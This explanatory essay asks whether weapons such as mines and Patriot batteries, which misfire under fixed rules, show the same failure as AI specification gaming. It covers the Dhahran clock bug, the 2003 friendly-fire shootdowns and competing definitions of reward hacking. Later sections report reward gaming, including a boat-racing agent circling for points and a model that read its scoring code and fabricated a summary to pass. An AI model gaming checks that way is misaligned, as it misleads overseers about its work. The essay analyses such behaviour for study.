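# Specification gaming and plain misspecification in fixed-logic weapons

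## Fixed-logic weapons and how they pick targets

A fixed-logic weapon selects and engages targets by rules that people set before use and that do not change while it operates. Examples include landmines, the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, and air-defence batteries that run on pre-programmed criteria. Any of them can cause an unintended engagement, which is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study a failure that looks similar, called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose. Whether the two failures are the same affects how engineers should look for them, test for them and repair them.

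In July 2024, a family of six was driving home in Kharkiv Oblast, Ukraine, when the driver took a shortcut along a dirt road through the woods and hit a mine. All six died, including a two-month-old girl and a five-year-old boy. Police provisionally identified the mine as a Russian TM-62P anti-tank mine, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Family with two children killed in Kharkiv Oblast by Russian landmine* (2024). If the mine was working properly, it followed its trigger rule by exploding when something heavy pressed on it, though its makers intended it for tanks. The case raises the question of whether this was specification gaming or plain misspecification, in which the rule was just a poor description of a tank.

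Such deaths are common enough that organisations count them every year. According to *487 casualties of anti-vehicle mines incidents reported in 2017*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), more than half of those casualties were civilians.

### From sensor to force

Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, described the common mechanism in a 2019 discussion paper. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and an analysis step compares the data with conditions that people set earlier. If the conditions are met, the weapon applies force at that time and place without anyone examining the sensor data first. Article 36 contrasts this with a rifle or an ordinary bomb, where a commander judges that the target is at a particular place and time and directs force there. The commander using a sensor-triggered weapon chooses a type of target,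 an area and a period, but not the exact time and place of the strike.

An anti-vehicle mine works mechanically. A pressure plate is the sensor, the compression of a spring serves as the analysis, and the explosive supplies the force. Article 36 gives 150 kg as an indicative threshold, compared with 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine. A James Madison University guide to munitions puts the usual range for anti-tank mines at 300 to 400 pounds (roughly 136 to 181 kg) and notes that an adjusted fuze can respond to much less, even to a running soldier. The mine explodes if the load on the plate exceeds the threshold and otherwise waits. A small car weighs about a tonne, so a single wheel puts some 250 kg on the plate and sets off the mine, just as a tank would.

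An automatic close-in gun, usually mounted on a warship, shoots down missiles in their last seconds of flight. Roughly, its rule is to fire if an object returns the radar echo of a missile, moves at a missile's speed and is heading towards the ship. A human operator normally supervises and can cancel or suspend the attack, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The rule can also contain exceptions. Article 36 discusses a ship's missile defence that would stop firing when the radar signature of an aircraft was about to cross its line of fire. But this exception relies on a sensor description of an aircraft, which can also be wrong.

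GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditing agency, describes how the US Army's Patriot air-defence battery picks targets. Operators tell the software which types of object to intercept. In the Gulf War of 1991 they chose ballistic missiles, such as Iraq's Scuds. When the radar detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses its velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate the "range gate", the patch of sky where a Scud should appear next. It ignores echoes from outside the gate. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud, and the battery launches if the object is within firing range. The computer therefore checks how an object moves as well as what its first echo looks like. Conditions of this general kind also led a Patriot battery to shoot down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

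The Patriot's logic was fixed in the sense that the weapon did not revise it while running. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and each time a battery had to shut down for at least an hour or two while crews installed the new version.

### The target profile

Moyes (2019), in *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The mine's profile is a load above 150 kg, and the Patriot's is the whole sequence of echo, velocity, predicted position and range. Moyes also wrote Article 36's longer discussion paper on the subject.

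Every such profile is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. The designer begins with a human concept, such as an enemy tank. Sensors can't register that concept, only physical signals such as pressure, heat, sound or reflected radio waves, so the designer picks a measurable property of tanks to represent them. Anything else with that property also fits the profile. In Article 36's account, the weapon attacks "the source of certain patterns of sensor data", and the profile can only approximate intent.

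Some approximations are much rougher than others. Article 36 gives the example of a system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. Even this signature is a stand-in, since a ship sounds the same after its crew surrenders. Weapons such as the Russian PTKM-1R anti-tank mine fall between that system and the pressure plate. The mine selects vehicles by type from noise and ground vibration at up to 50 metres, as shown in The Guardian's *Russian mines in use in Ukraine* (2022). A family car is much less likely to match that profile than to meet a simple weight threshold, but a heavy civilian tracked vehicle might still match it.

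Narrowing a target profile can make a weapon miss real targets whose sensor data deviate slightly from the pattern. A crude profile takes in more bystanders, so their safety depends more on where and when people use the weapon. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander who uses it to destroy armoured vehicles where civilian and military traffic mix has to count the civilian vehicles as possible targets. In Article 36's view, not knowing that those vehicles fell within the profile would be no excuse.

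The ICRC adopted the same idea for its definition of autonomous weapons, in a paper first published in October 2025 and updated in 2026. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, in response to sensor data and on the basis of a generalized target profile. The technology can be rudimentary and need not use AI. The ICRC counts mines and close-in guns as autonomous weapons already in use. It treats learning as an aggravating factor. If machine learning can change how a weapon functions after activation, the user cannot foresee its effects, and the ICRC thinks such a weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature. Because the definition depends on the target profile, a pressure mine, which selects targets by a proxy but does not learn, belongs to the same legal debate as an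 AI-guided drone.

### Four kinds of failure

A weapon can hit the wrong thing for different reasons. In its discussion of indiscriminate weapons, the ICRC lists several things that have to go right: the design of the profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software or fuze that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself. For comparison with specification gaming, it helps to sort failures slightly differently, by whether the fault lies in a physical part, the code, the rule, or the fit between the rule and its surroundings.

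A **hardware fault** occurs when a physical part does not do what the design requires. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) tracks explosive remnants of war, which include ordnance that failed to explode. In a shell with a defective fuze, the rule to explode on impact is clear, but the mechanism does not carry it out.

An **implementation bug** is a fault in the program that makes a system depart from its written specification. On 25 February 1991 the Patriot unit guarding the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud and never fired at it. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

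The cause was the way the Patriot's computer calculated time. It counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the truncated value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which made every time reading about one part in a million too small. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or 0.3433 seconds.

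By itself this should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time that elapses between two radar pulses, and if both readings are short by the same tiny fraction, the errors almost cancel. Skeel's further inquiries explained why they did not. When programmers adapted the twenty-year-old code to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert the call in all of them. The computer ended up subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the entire accumulated error passed into the prediction of where the Scud would be. GAO tabulated how far the range gate drifted:

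| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot Project Office officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Rebooting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours, and on 16 February it released corrected software. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not define how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

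The written rule was to look for the Scud where its velocity and the elapsed time would put it. The rule was sound, but the program calculated a different place, so the failure at Dhahran was a bug. It also had a second cause. The Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft flying at about twice the speed of sound and to stay only a few hours at one location, and the flaw would hardly have shown under those conditions.

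**Misspecification** occurs when the rule as written does not match what its designers intended, and it can happen even when every component works. On 23 May 2022, a TM-62 anti-vehicle mine killed a tractor driver in a field near Kyivka, in Ukraine's Chernihiv region. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of another TM-62-series mine from the same field, fitted with a pressure-activated fuze. If the mine that killed the driver had a similar fuze, it did not malfunction, because the fuze used weight as a proxy for a military vehicle and the tractor was heavy enough to trigger it.

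One could object that this is not a mismatch. ICBL-CMC, the campaign that publishes the *Landmine Monitor*, defines antivehicle mines as munitions designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of "a vehicle". It does not specify a military vehicle, so a tractor is an intended target under that definition. The mismatch appears only when the rule is compared with a narrower intent, such as that of a commander who laid the mine to stop armour. If whoever laid it also wanted to keep farmers off the land, the rule matched the intent and there was no misspecification. Whether a mine is misspecified therefore depends on whose intent it is judged against, and the designer's can differ from the user's.

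A rule or model is **brittle** if it fails sharply outside the conditions its designers assumed. The word comes from work on expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge of one domain, usually as hand-written rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called these programs "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated. Mycin, for example, diagnosed bacterial diseases without any general knowledge of life and death, and it replied "unrecognized response" when a user told it that the patient was dead. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described large software in general as brittle when it met problems its builders had not foreseen.

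Mines in Syria fit that description. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that casualties there rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government. The figure includes unexploded ordnance, so trigger rules account for only part of it. The mines' triggers had not changed, but different people were now moving over them.

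A mine's weight threshold is both brittle and misspecified as a rule for identifying enemy vehicles. It works tolerably well while only armies use a road, and badly once civilians drive on it. The rule never matched the intent, and the change in surroundings exposed the mismatch. Brittleness and misspecification differ only in edge cases. A rule that goes wrong under the conditions its designers planned for is misspecified without being brittle. A rule can also be brittle even though the designer wrote down exactly what they meant. Suppose a designer specifies a mine only for a fenced minefield under military watch, a restriction that international law already places on certain mines. If somebody lays it on an open road, the rule fails because it is brittle.

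### Objectives, policies and optimizers

None of these four failures requires a search for a loophole. The standard example of specification gaming does involve a search, and describing it takes three more terms. An objective states what a system should achieve, often as a score that ranks outcomes from worse to better. A policy is a rule for what a system does in every situation. An optimizer is a process that searches among options and favours those that score higher on some measure.

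OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI agent that the company trained with reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. Most people would say the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing quickly.

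The trained agent never finished the race. It steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute this behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They treat the points as a shaping reward, a partial reward on the way to the real goal, and note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward gives the agent points for moving to a better position and deducts the same number for moving back. Driving in a circle would then earn nothing, but the CoastRunners targets gave points on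 every lap.

The boat and the mine each depend on a proxy, points for the boat and weight for the mine, and in each case the proxy did not match what people wanted. But the boat's circling policy came from a search. The scoring was flawed before the agent ever played, and training found the flaw because circling scored higher than racing. The mine's policy is to explode above the threshold and otherwise wait. It has no score to raise and does not compare options, and if a hundred lighter loads pass over it, the rule is the same for the next car. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They do not mention search in this definition, and whether it covers the mine as well as the boat is open to dispute.

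## The Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado in 2003

A mine explodes when a single condition is met, without a human decision. The Patriot battery that destroyed a British jet over Kuwait in March 2003 checked several conditions in software, and soldiers made the final decision to launch. British and American inquiries examined the loss in enough detail to distinguish errors in the software's rule from other errors that contributed.

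### The engagement

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, carried a pilot and a navigator. The fullest public account of the shootdown is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

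Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the crew ran through their checks and noted that the switches for identification friend or foe (IFF) were in the right position. In IFF, a ground station or another aircraft sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on the friendly aircraft automatically answers with a code. The pilot then began the descent. In his MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, Scott McCarthy (2013) describes the descent as a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until just before the approach and then dives towards the runway.

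A US Army Patriot battery near Camp Doha was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer tracked ZG710, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's transmissions to destroy the radar. The crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer, which was one of the characteristics the system used to recognise hostile missiles.

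The Board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of the human side of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents. Either way, the crew had little time to consult anyone. They launched, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Both airmen died instantly, and neither had started to eject.

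The Board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors behind the accident. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was operating without a proper link to its battalion headquarters, not that the weapon fired without human involvement. Soldiers fired the missile in "perceived self-defense" and in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the US Central Command findings in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

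The computer's criteria defined what counted as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's rules of engagement allowed them to fire on one in self-defence. The crew relied mainly on the computer's classification when applying those rules, so they could follow their orders exactly and still repeat its error.

### How a friendly jet came to match

The Board named eight contributory factors. None of them is an implementation bug, since the computer applied its criteria as programmers had written them. They fall under the other kinds of failure or concern the organisation around the weapon.

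The criteria were misspecified. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them "very broad", in the Board's words. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. In this war, Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles and were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned air-defence role. Any aircraft that met the missile criteria, friendly or enemy, was therefore a false match.

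A broad profile might suit someone who wants one set of criteria to catch any anti-radiation missile anywhere, but not a commander in Kuwait with friendly jets landing nearby. Operators can enter narrower criteria by hand through the battery's tabular displays. McCarthy faults the battalion headquarters for never telling the crew to do so, even though a voice relay was available. People could change the logic before the engagement but not during it, and they left the worldwide criteria in place.

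The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710's transponder answered a single challenge during the whole mission, and concluded that the most likely explanation was a power supply failure. Ground crew had checked the transponder's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. The Board ruled out the navigator having switched the system off. Some power supply failures of that type gave no warning in the cockpit, and a crew unaware of the failure would not know to use the procedures for flying without a working transponder.

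All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that might have identified the Tornado, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. In practice, the battery could recognise friendly aircraft only through the other mode, which relied on equipment in the Tornado that had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this isolation might explain why the codes were missing. The isolation also prevented the crew from seeing the wider air picture. Access to that picture would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

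Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, while the British Board also blamed the classification criteria. The Board accepted that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. But a silent transponder alone could not have led Patriot to classify the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Mode 4 performed very poorly throughout the war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, so other coalition aircraft probably failed to answer Patriot's Mode 4 queries too. ZG710 was silent and also flew a path that fit the criteria for a missile. The rule treated silence as a sign of hostility, which made it unreliable whenever a friendly aircraft's transponder failed.

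The crew were the last safeguard against a false alarm, but their training had made them less likely to catch one. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but it covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq and did not focus on spotting false alarms. The Board believed that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

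Hawley traces that trust to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test had shown that they could. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

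The other factors were less directly connected to the battery. ZG710 kept to the published speeds and heights for its approach, but planners had set these without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were or the likely arcs of their missiles. The instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF were misleading. The Board also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft once the computer had classified it as a missile.

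### Forty-one thousand sorties and nine missiles

Broad criteria do more damage when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or about 4,600 sorties for each engagement. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls learning from a contractor's engineer that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been flying.

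The arithmetic is simple. Let *N* be the number of friendly sorties and *f* the chance that a battery mistakes one for a missile and fires on it. Let *M* be the number of enemy missiles and *d* the chance that a battery engages each one. The expected share of engagements that fall on friendly aircraft is then roughly

*fN* / (*fN* + *dM*).

Suppose *f* is one in 20,000, so the system handles 99.995 percent of friendly sorties correctly. Over 41,000 sorties, it would engage an expected 2.05 friendly aircraft. If the batteries also engage all nine missiles, friendly aircraft make up 2.05 of 11.05 engagements, or about 19 percent. The other rows of the table vary the error rate and the number of missiles.

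| Enemy missiles | Chance of firing on a friendly sortie | Friendly aircraft engaged (expected) | Share of all engagements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 in 2,000 | 20.5 | 69% |
| 9 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.05 | 19% |
| 9 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 900 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.05 | 0.2% |

The weapon is exactly as accurate in the last row as in the second, and the same two aircraft are lost, but they are hard to notice among 900 correct engagements. A commander who judges the system by the share of its launches that are correct would think it excellent in the last row's war, but dangerous in the second's.

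US Patriot units actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent, as Hawley reports. The close match with the second row is not evidence for that row's rate of one in 20,000, which is illustrative and happens to be about the same as two losses in 41,000 sorties. The loss rate per sortie also doesn't measure the computer's error rate, because many sorties never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, the rate of wrongful engagements would be one in a million. However, the count of wrongful engagements leaves out any aircraft that the computer misclassified but the crew did not fire on.

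Two losses are also a very small sample. If the expected number of friendly losses is 2.05, a war of the same size would have none about one time in eight (*e*^−2.05 ≈ 0.13). A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the criteria are sound. Patriot had a clean record in the 1991 Gulf War, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses. Hawley argues that the Army's satisfaction with the system turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in its automatic mode.

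Nine of the 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles. The other two were against aircraft, one of which the computer had also labelled a ballistic missile. That leaves one engagement under the anti-radiation criteria, against the Tornado, ZG710. There were no real anti-radiation missiles to engage, so *M* is zero and the formula gives a friendly share of 100 percent for any error rate above zero. Tighter criteria would have made such an error less likely, but might have caused the battery to miss a real missile.

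### The Navy jet eleven days later

After the Tornado was lost, some Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before engaging. On 2 April 2003, with this precaution in place, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

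Investigators gave different explanations. Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), described a series of human confirmations. One battery took the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified it as a missile and concluded that it was a target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

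In Hawley's 2017 account, the system reported a ballistic-missile track when there was no missile or aircraft there. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. The seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

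These versions are hard to reconcile. Hawley himself had written in 2007 that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That conflicts with the account that the launcher fired by itself. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

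The disagreement affects how to classify the failure. If the batteries tracked the jet and classified it as a missile, the misspecification was the same as in the Tornado case, with a different target profile. The second battery's agreement was then weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries with the same criteria can make the same mistake. If the track came from interference, the sensor data were wrong before the system applied any rule, and tighter criteria for telling missiles from aircraft might not have helped. The person who gave the order to the launchers made a further error, because they did not know, or forgot in the moment, what the system would do next.

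The inquiries also treated the people differently. Soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, whereas the Tornado crew had followed theirs. Central Command nevertheless decided that no discipline was warranted. An Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, arguing that he could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

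### What the inquiries asked for, and what changed

The RAF Board made 12 recommendations. The five in the published summary deal with transponders, planning and the sharing of findings. The Board asked for research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and for closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF challenge and reply after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work in all failure modes. None of the published measures would change the Patriot's criteria. The weapon was American, so the Board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the United States did.

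The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, and was puzzled that a weakness seen in many training exercises had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. It called for safe return corridors for aircraft and better data sharing among air-defence systems, since a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also asked for more operator control over Patriot's main actions, supported by changes to software, displays and training. These remedies mostly add sources of information and chances for a person to object. McCarthy's thesis addresses the rule more directly, recommending that the criteria be matched to the threats expected in each theatre and that crews be trained to identify targets without relying on the computer's label.

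After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting approval often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view this effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Army later replaced the improvised standby procedure with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley's team wanted deeper reform based on long practice with difficult cases, and that largely stalled. In a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the problems of the war, the team still saw frequent simulated friendly-fire incidents.

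A later Army manual, as Brookings describes it, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. The manual-only rule protects aircraft that the computer classifies as aircraft. The computer had classified ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile, so if that error recurred, a jet would be in a category that crews typically engage automatically.

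### Friendly fire since 2024

Reports on more recent, outwardly similar losses point mostly to human error. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Its crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Faults in the ship's IFF and data link contributed. Investigators still called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and held him responsible because it was wrong given all the information available to him.

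Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at the start of March 2026, and all six crew members survived. Surface-to-air missiles were suspected at first, but initial incident reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

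The cause of the latest case is less clear. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Iran's military used the word "misidentification", according to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. Central Command's full investigation is still open.

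The captain of the Gettysburg reached a conclusion that the available information did not support. The Patriot's computer, by contrast, classified ZG710 correctly by its own criteria. The Tornado was descending towards the battery with its transponder silent, which met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's radar searched the sky and the computer's program sorted whatever appeared, but like the mine, the computer had no score to raise and did not look for a way to make the jet qualify. If the crew had waited and the Tornado's path had changed, the computer would probably have dropped the classification.

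## Does a misfiring rule meet the definitions of specification gaming?

Neither the mine nor the Patriot's computer searched for a way to hit the wrong target. That rules out specification gaming only if gaming requires a search, and researchers' definitions since 2018 differ in their wording on this point.

### Which definitions require a search

The term spread through a public list of examples compiled in 2018 by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. She wrote of "finding a way to game the specified objective" and wanted behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Her examples included evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs and keep the ones that score best, so the hack did not have to come from a learning agent, but something had to find it. A pressure plate that can't tell a tractor from a tank is only a suboptimal way of recognising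 tanks, so her wording excludes it.

Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues defined specification gaming as satisfying a literal specification without achieving the intended outcome, and their definition didn't mention finding or hacks. Their opening illustration resembles a fixed rule. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink turn to metal. Touch is the condition and gold is the result, and no one in the story looks for a loophole. Their other everyday example does involve a search for a shortcut, by a student who copies homework instead of learning the material. When they discuss machines, they describe an agent "exploiting a loophole".

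Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, include the search for a method in their definition. They describe machine learning algorithms "finding ways to achieve the specified objective" by techniques unconnected with what the operator wanted. They add that the phenomenon is not specific to AI. A captive dolphin in Mississippi got fish for each piece of trash it brought to its handler, and it discovered that it could earn more by hiding trash in a corner and tearing off small pieces.

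Many researchers now use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing as specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it, starting from somebody optimizing an imperfect proxy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a two-part test for AI models that covers any unintended action with a high score. The broadest wording is in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

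| Source | Wording that implies a searcher | Wording that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krakovna's 2018 list | "finding a way to game"; "clearly hacks" | "literally satisfies the stated objective" |
| Krakovna and colleagues | "exploiting a loophole" (outside the definition) | "satisfies the literal specification of an objective" |
| Rudner and Toner | "finding ways" | none |
| Skalse and colleagues | "optimizing an imperfect proxy" | none |
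| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | none | "unintended" and "scores highly" |
| Rogero | "pursue an unexpected and undesirable strategy" | "one measure stands as a proxy for another" |

The two-part test does not require a search, but it does require an evaluation function, a procedure that scores the action. In one experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave AI models a set of tasks in separate files and left one file empty. The models knew that the scoring code checked only whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring code and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. A short script written to insert a stock summary whenever a file is empty would pass the same test without any search, because its answer would also be unintended and score highly.

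A mine receives no score for exploding, so under this test its explosion does not count as gaming. If an army rated its minefields by the number of vehicles they destroyed, destroying a tractor would raise the rating, and the same explosion would count as gaming. The test would therefore make the cause of a death depend on whether the army kept a score. It works well for its original purpose, measuring AI models that already have a score, but it is a poor guide to weapons that have none.

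Rogero argues that reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning. His example is a set of models that Zech and colleagues trained to find pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A mine also uses one measure as a proxy for another. But unlike a mine, the pneumonia models were produced by a search, even though it wasn't reinforcement learning. Training adjusted them to fit labelled scans, and the hospital shortcut survived because it improved the fit.

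Cassidy Laidlaw, in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, called reward hacking hard to define formally and said "you kind of know it when you see it". An entry on Krakovna's list shows how judging by eye can go wrong. In 2016, computer-controlled ships in the space game Elite Dangerous suddenly had absurdly powerful weapons. The entry describes the game's AI as having started to craft them, but the developer, Frontier, had blamed a networking issue in its statement *NPC AI update*. Frontier wrote that the issue let the AI "merge weapon stats and abilities", which could suggest that the ships were experimenting.

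They were not. Mark Allen, the programmer who fixed the problem, explained it in the forum thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon held a pointer, a stored memory address, to the 40 or 50 values that set properties such as its range and rate of fire. When control of a ship passed from one player's computer to another's, the pointer could end up at the data for a different weapon. A railgun would then read the values for a shotgun-like weapon and fire 12 railgun shots at once. This was an implementation bug. The weapons departed from their own specification, so it does not meet even the 2020 definition. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A simulator bug made that possible too, but the learning process found the bug and kept using it because sliding scored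 well.

### The argument that the failures are the same

The 2020 definition gives the best case for calling a misfire specification gaming. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.
2. A rule that fires exactly as written satisfies its literal specification.
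3. Nobody intended the outcome.
4. Therefore, a rule that fires as written on the wrong target is specification gaming.

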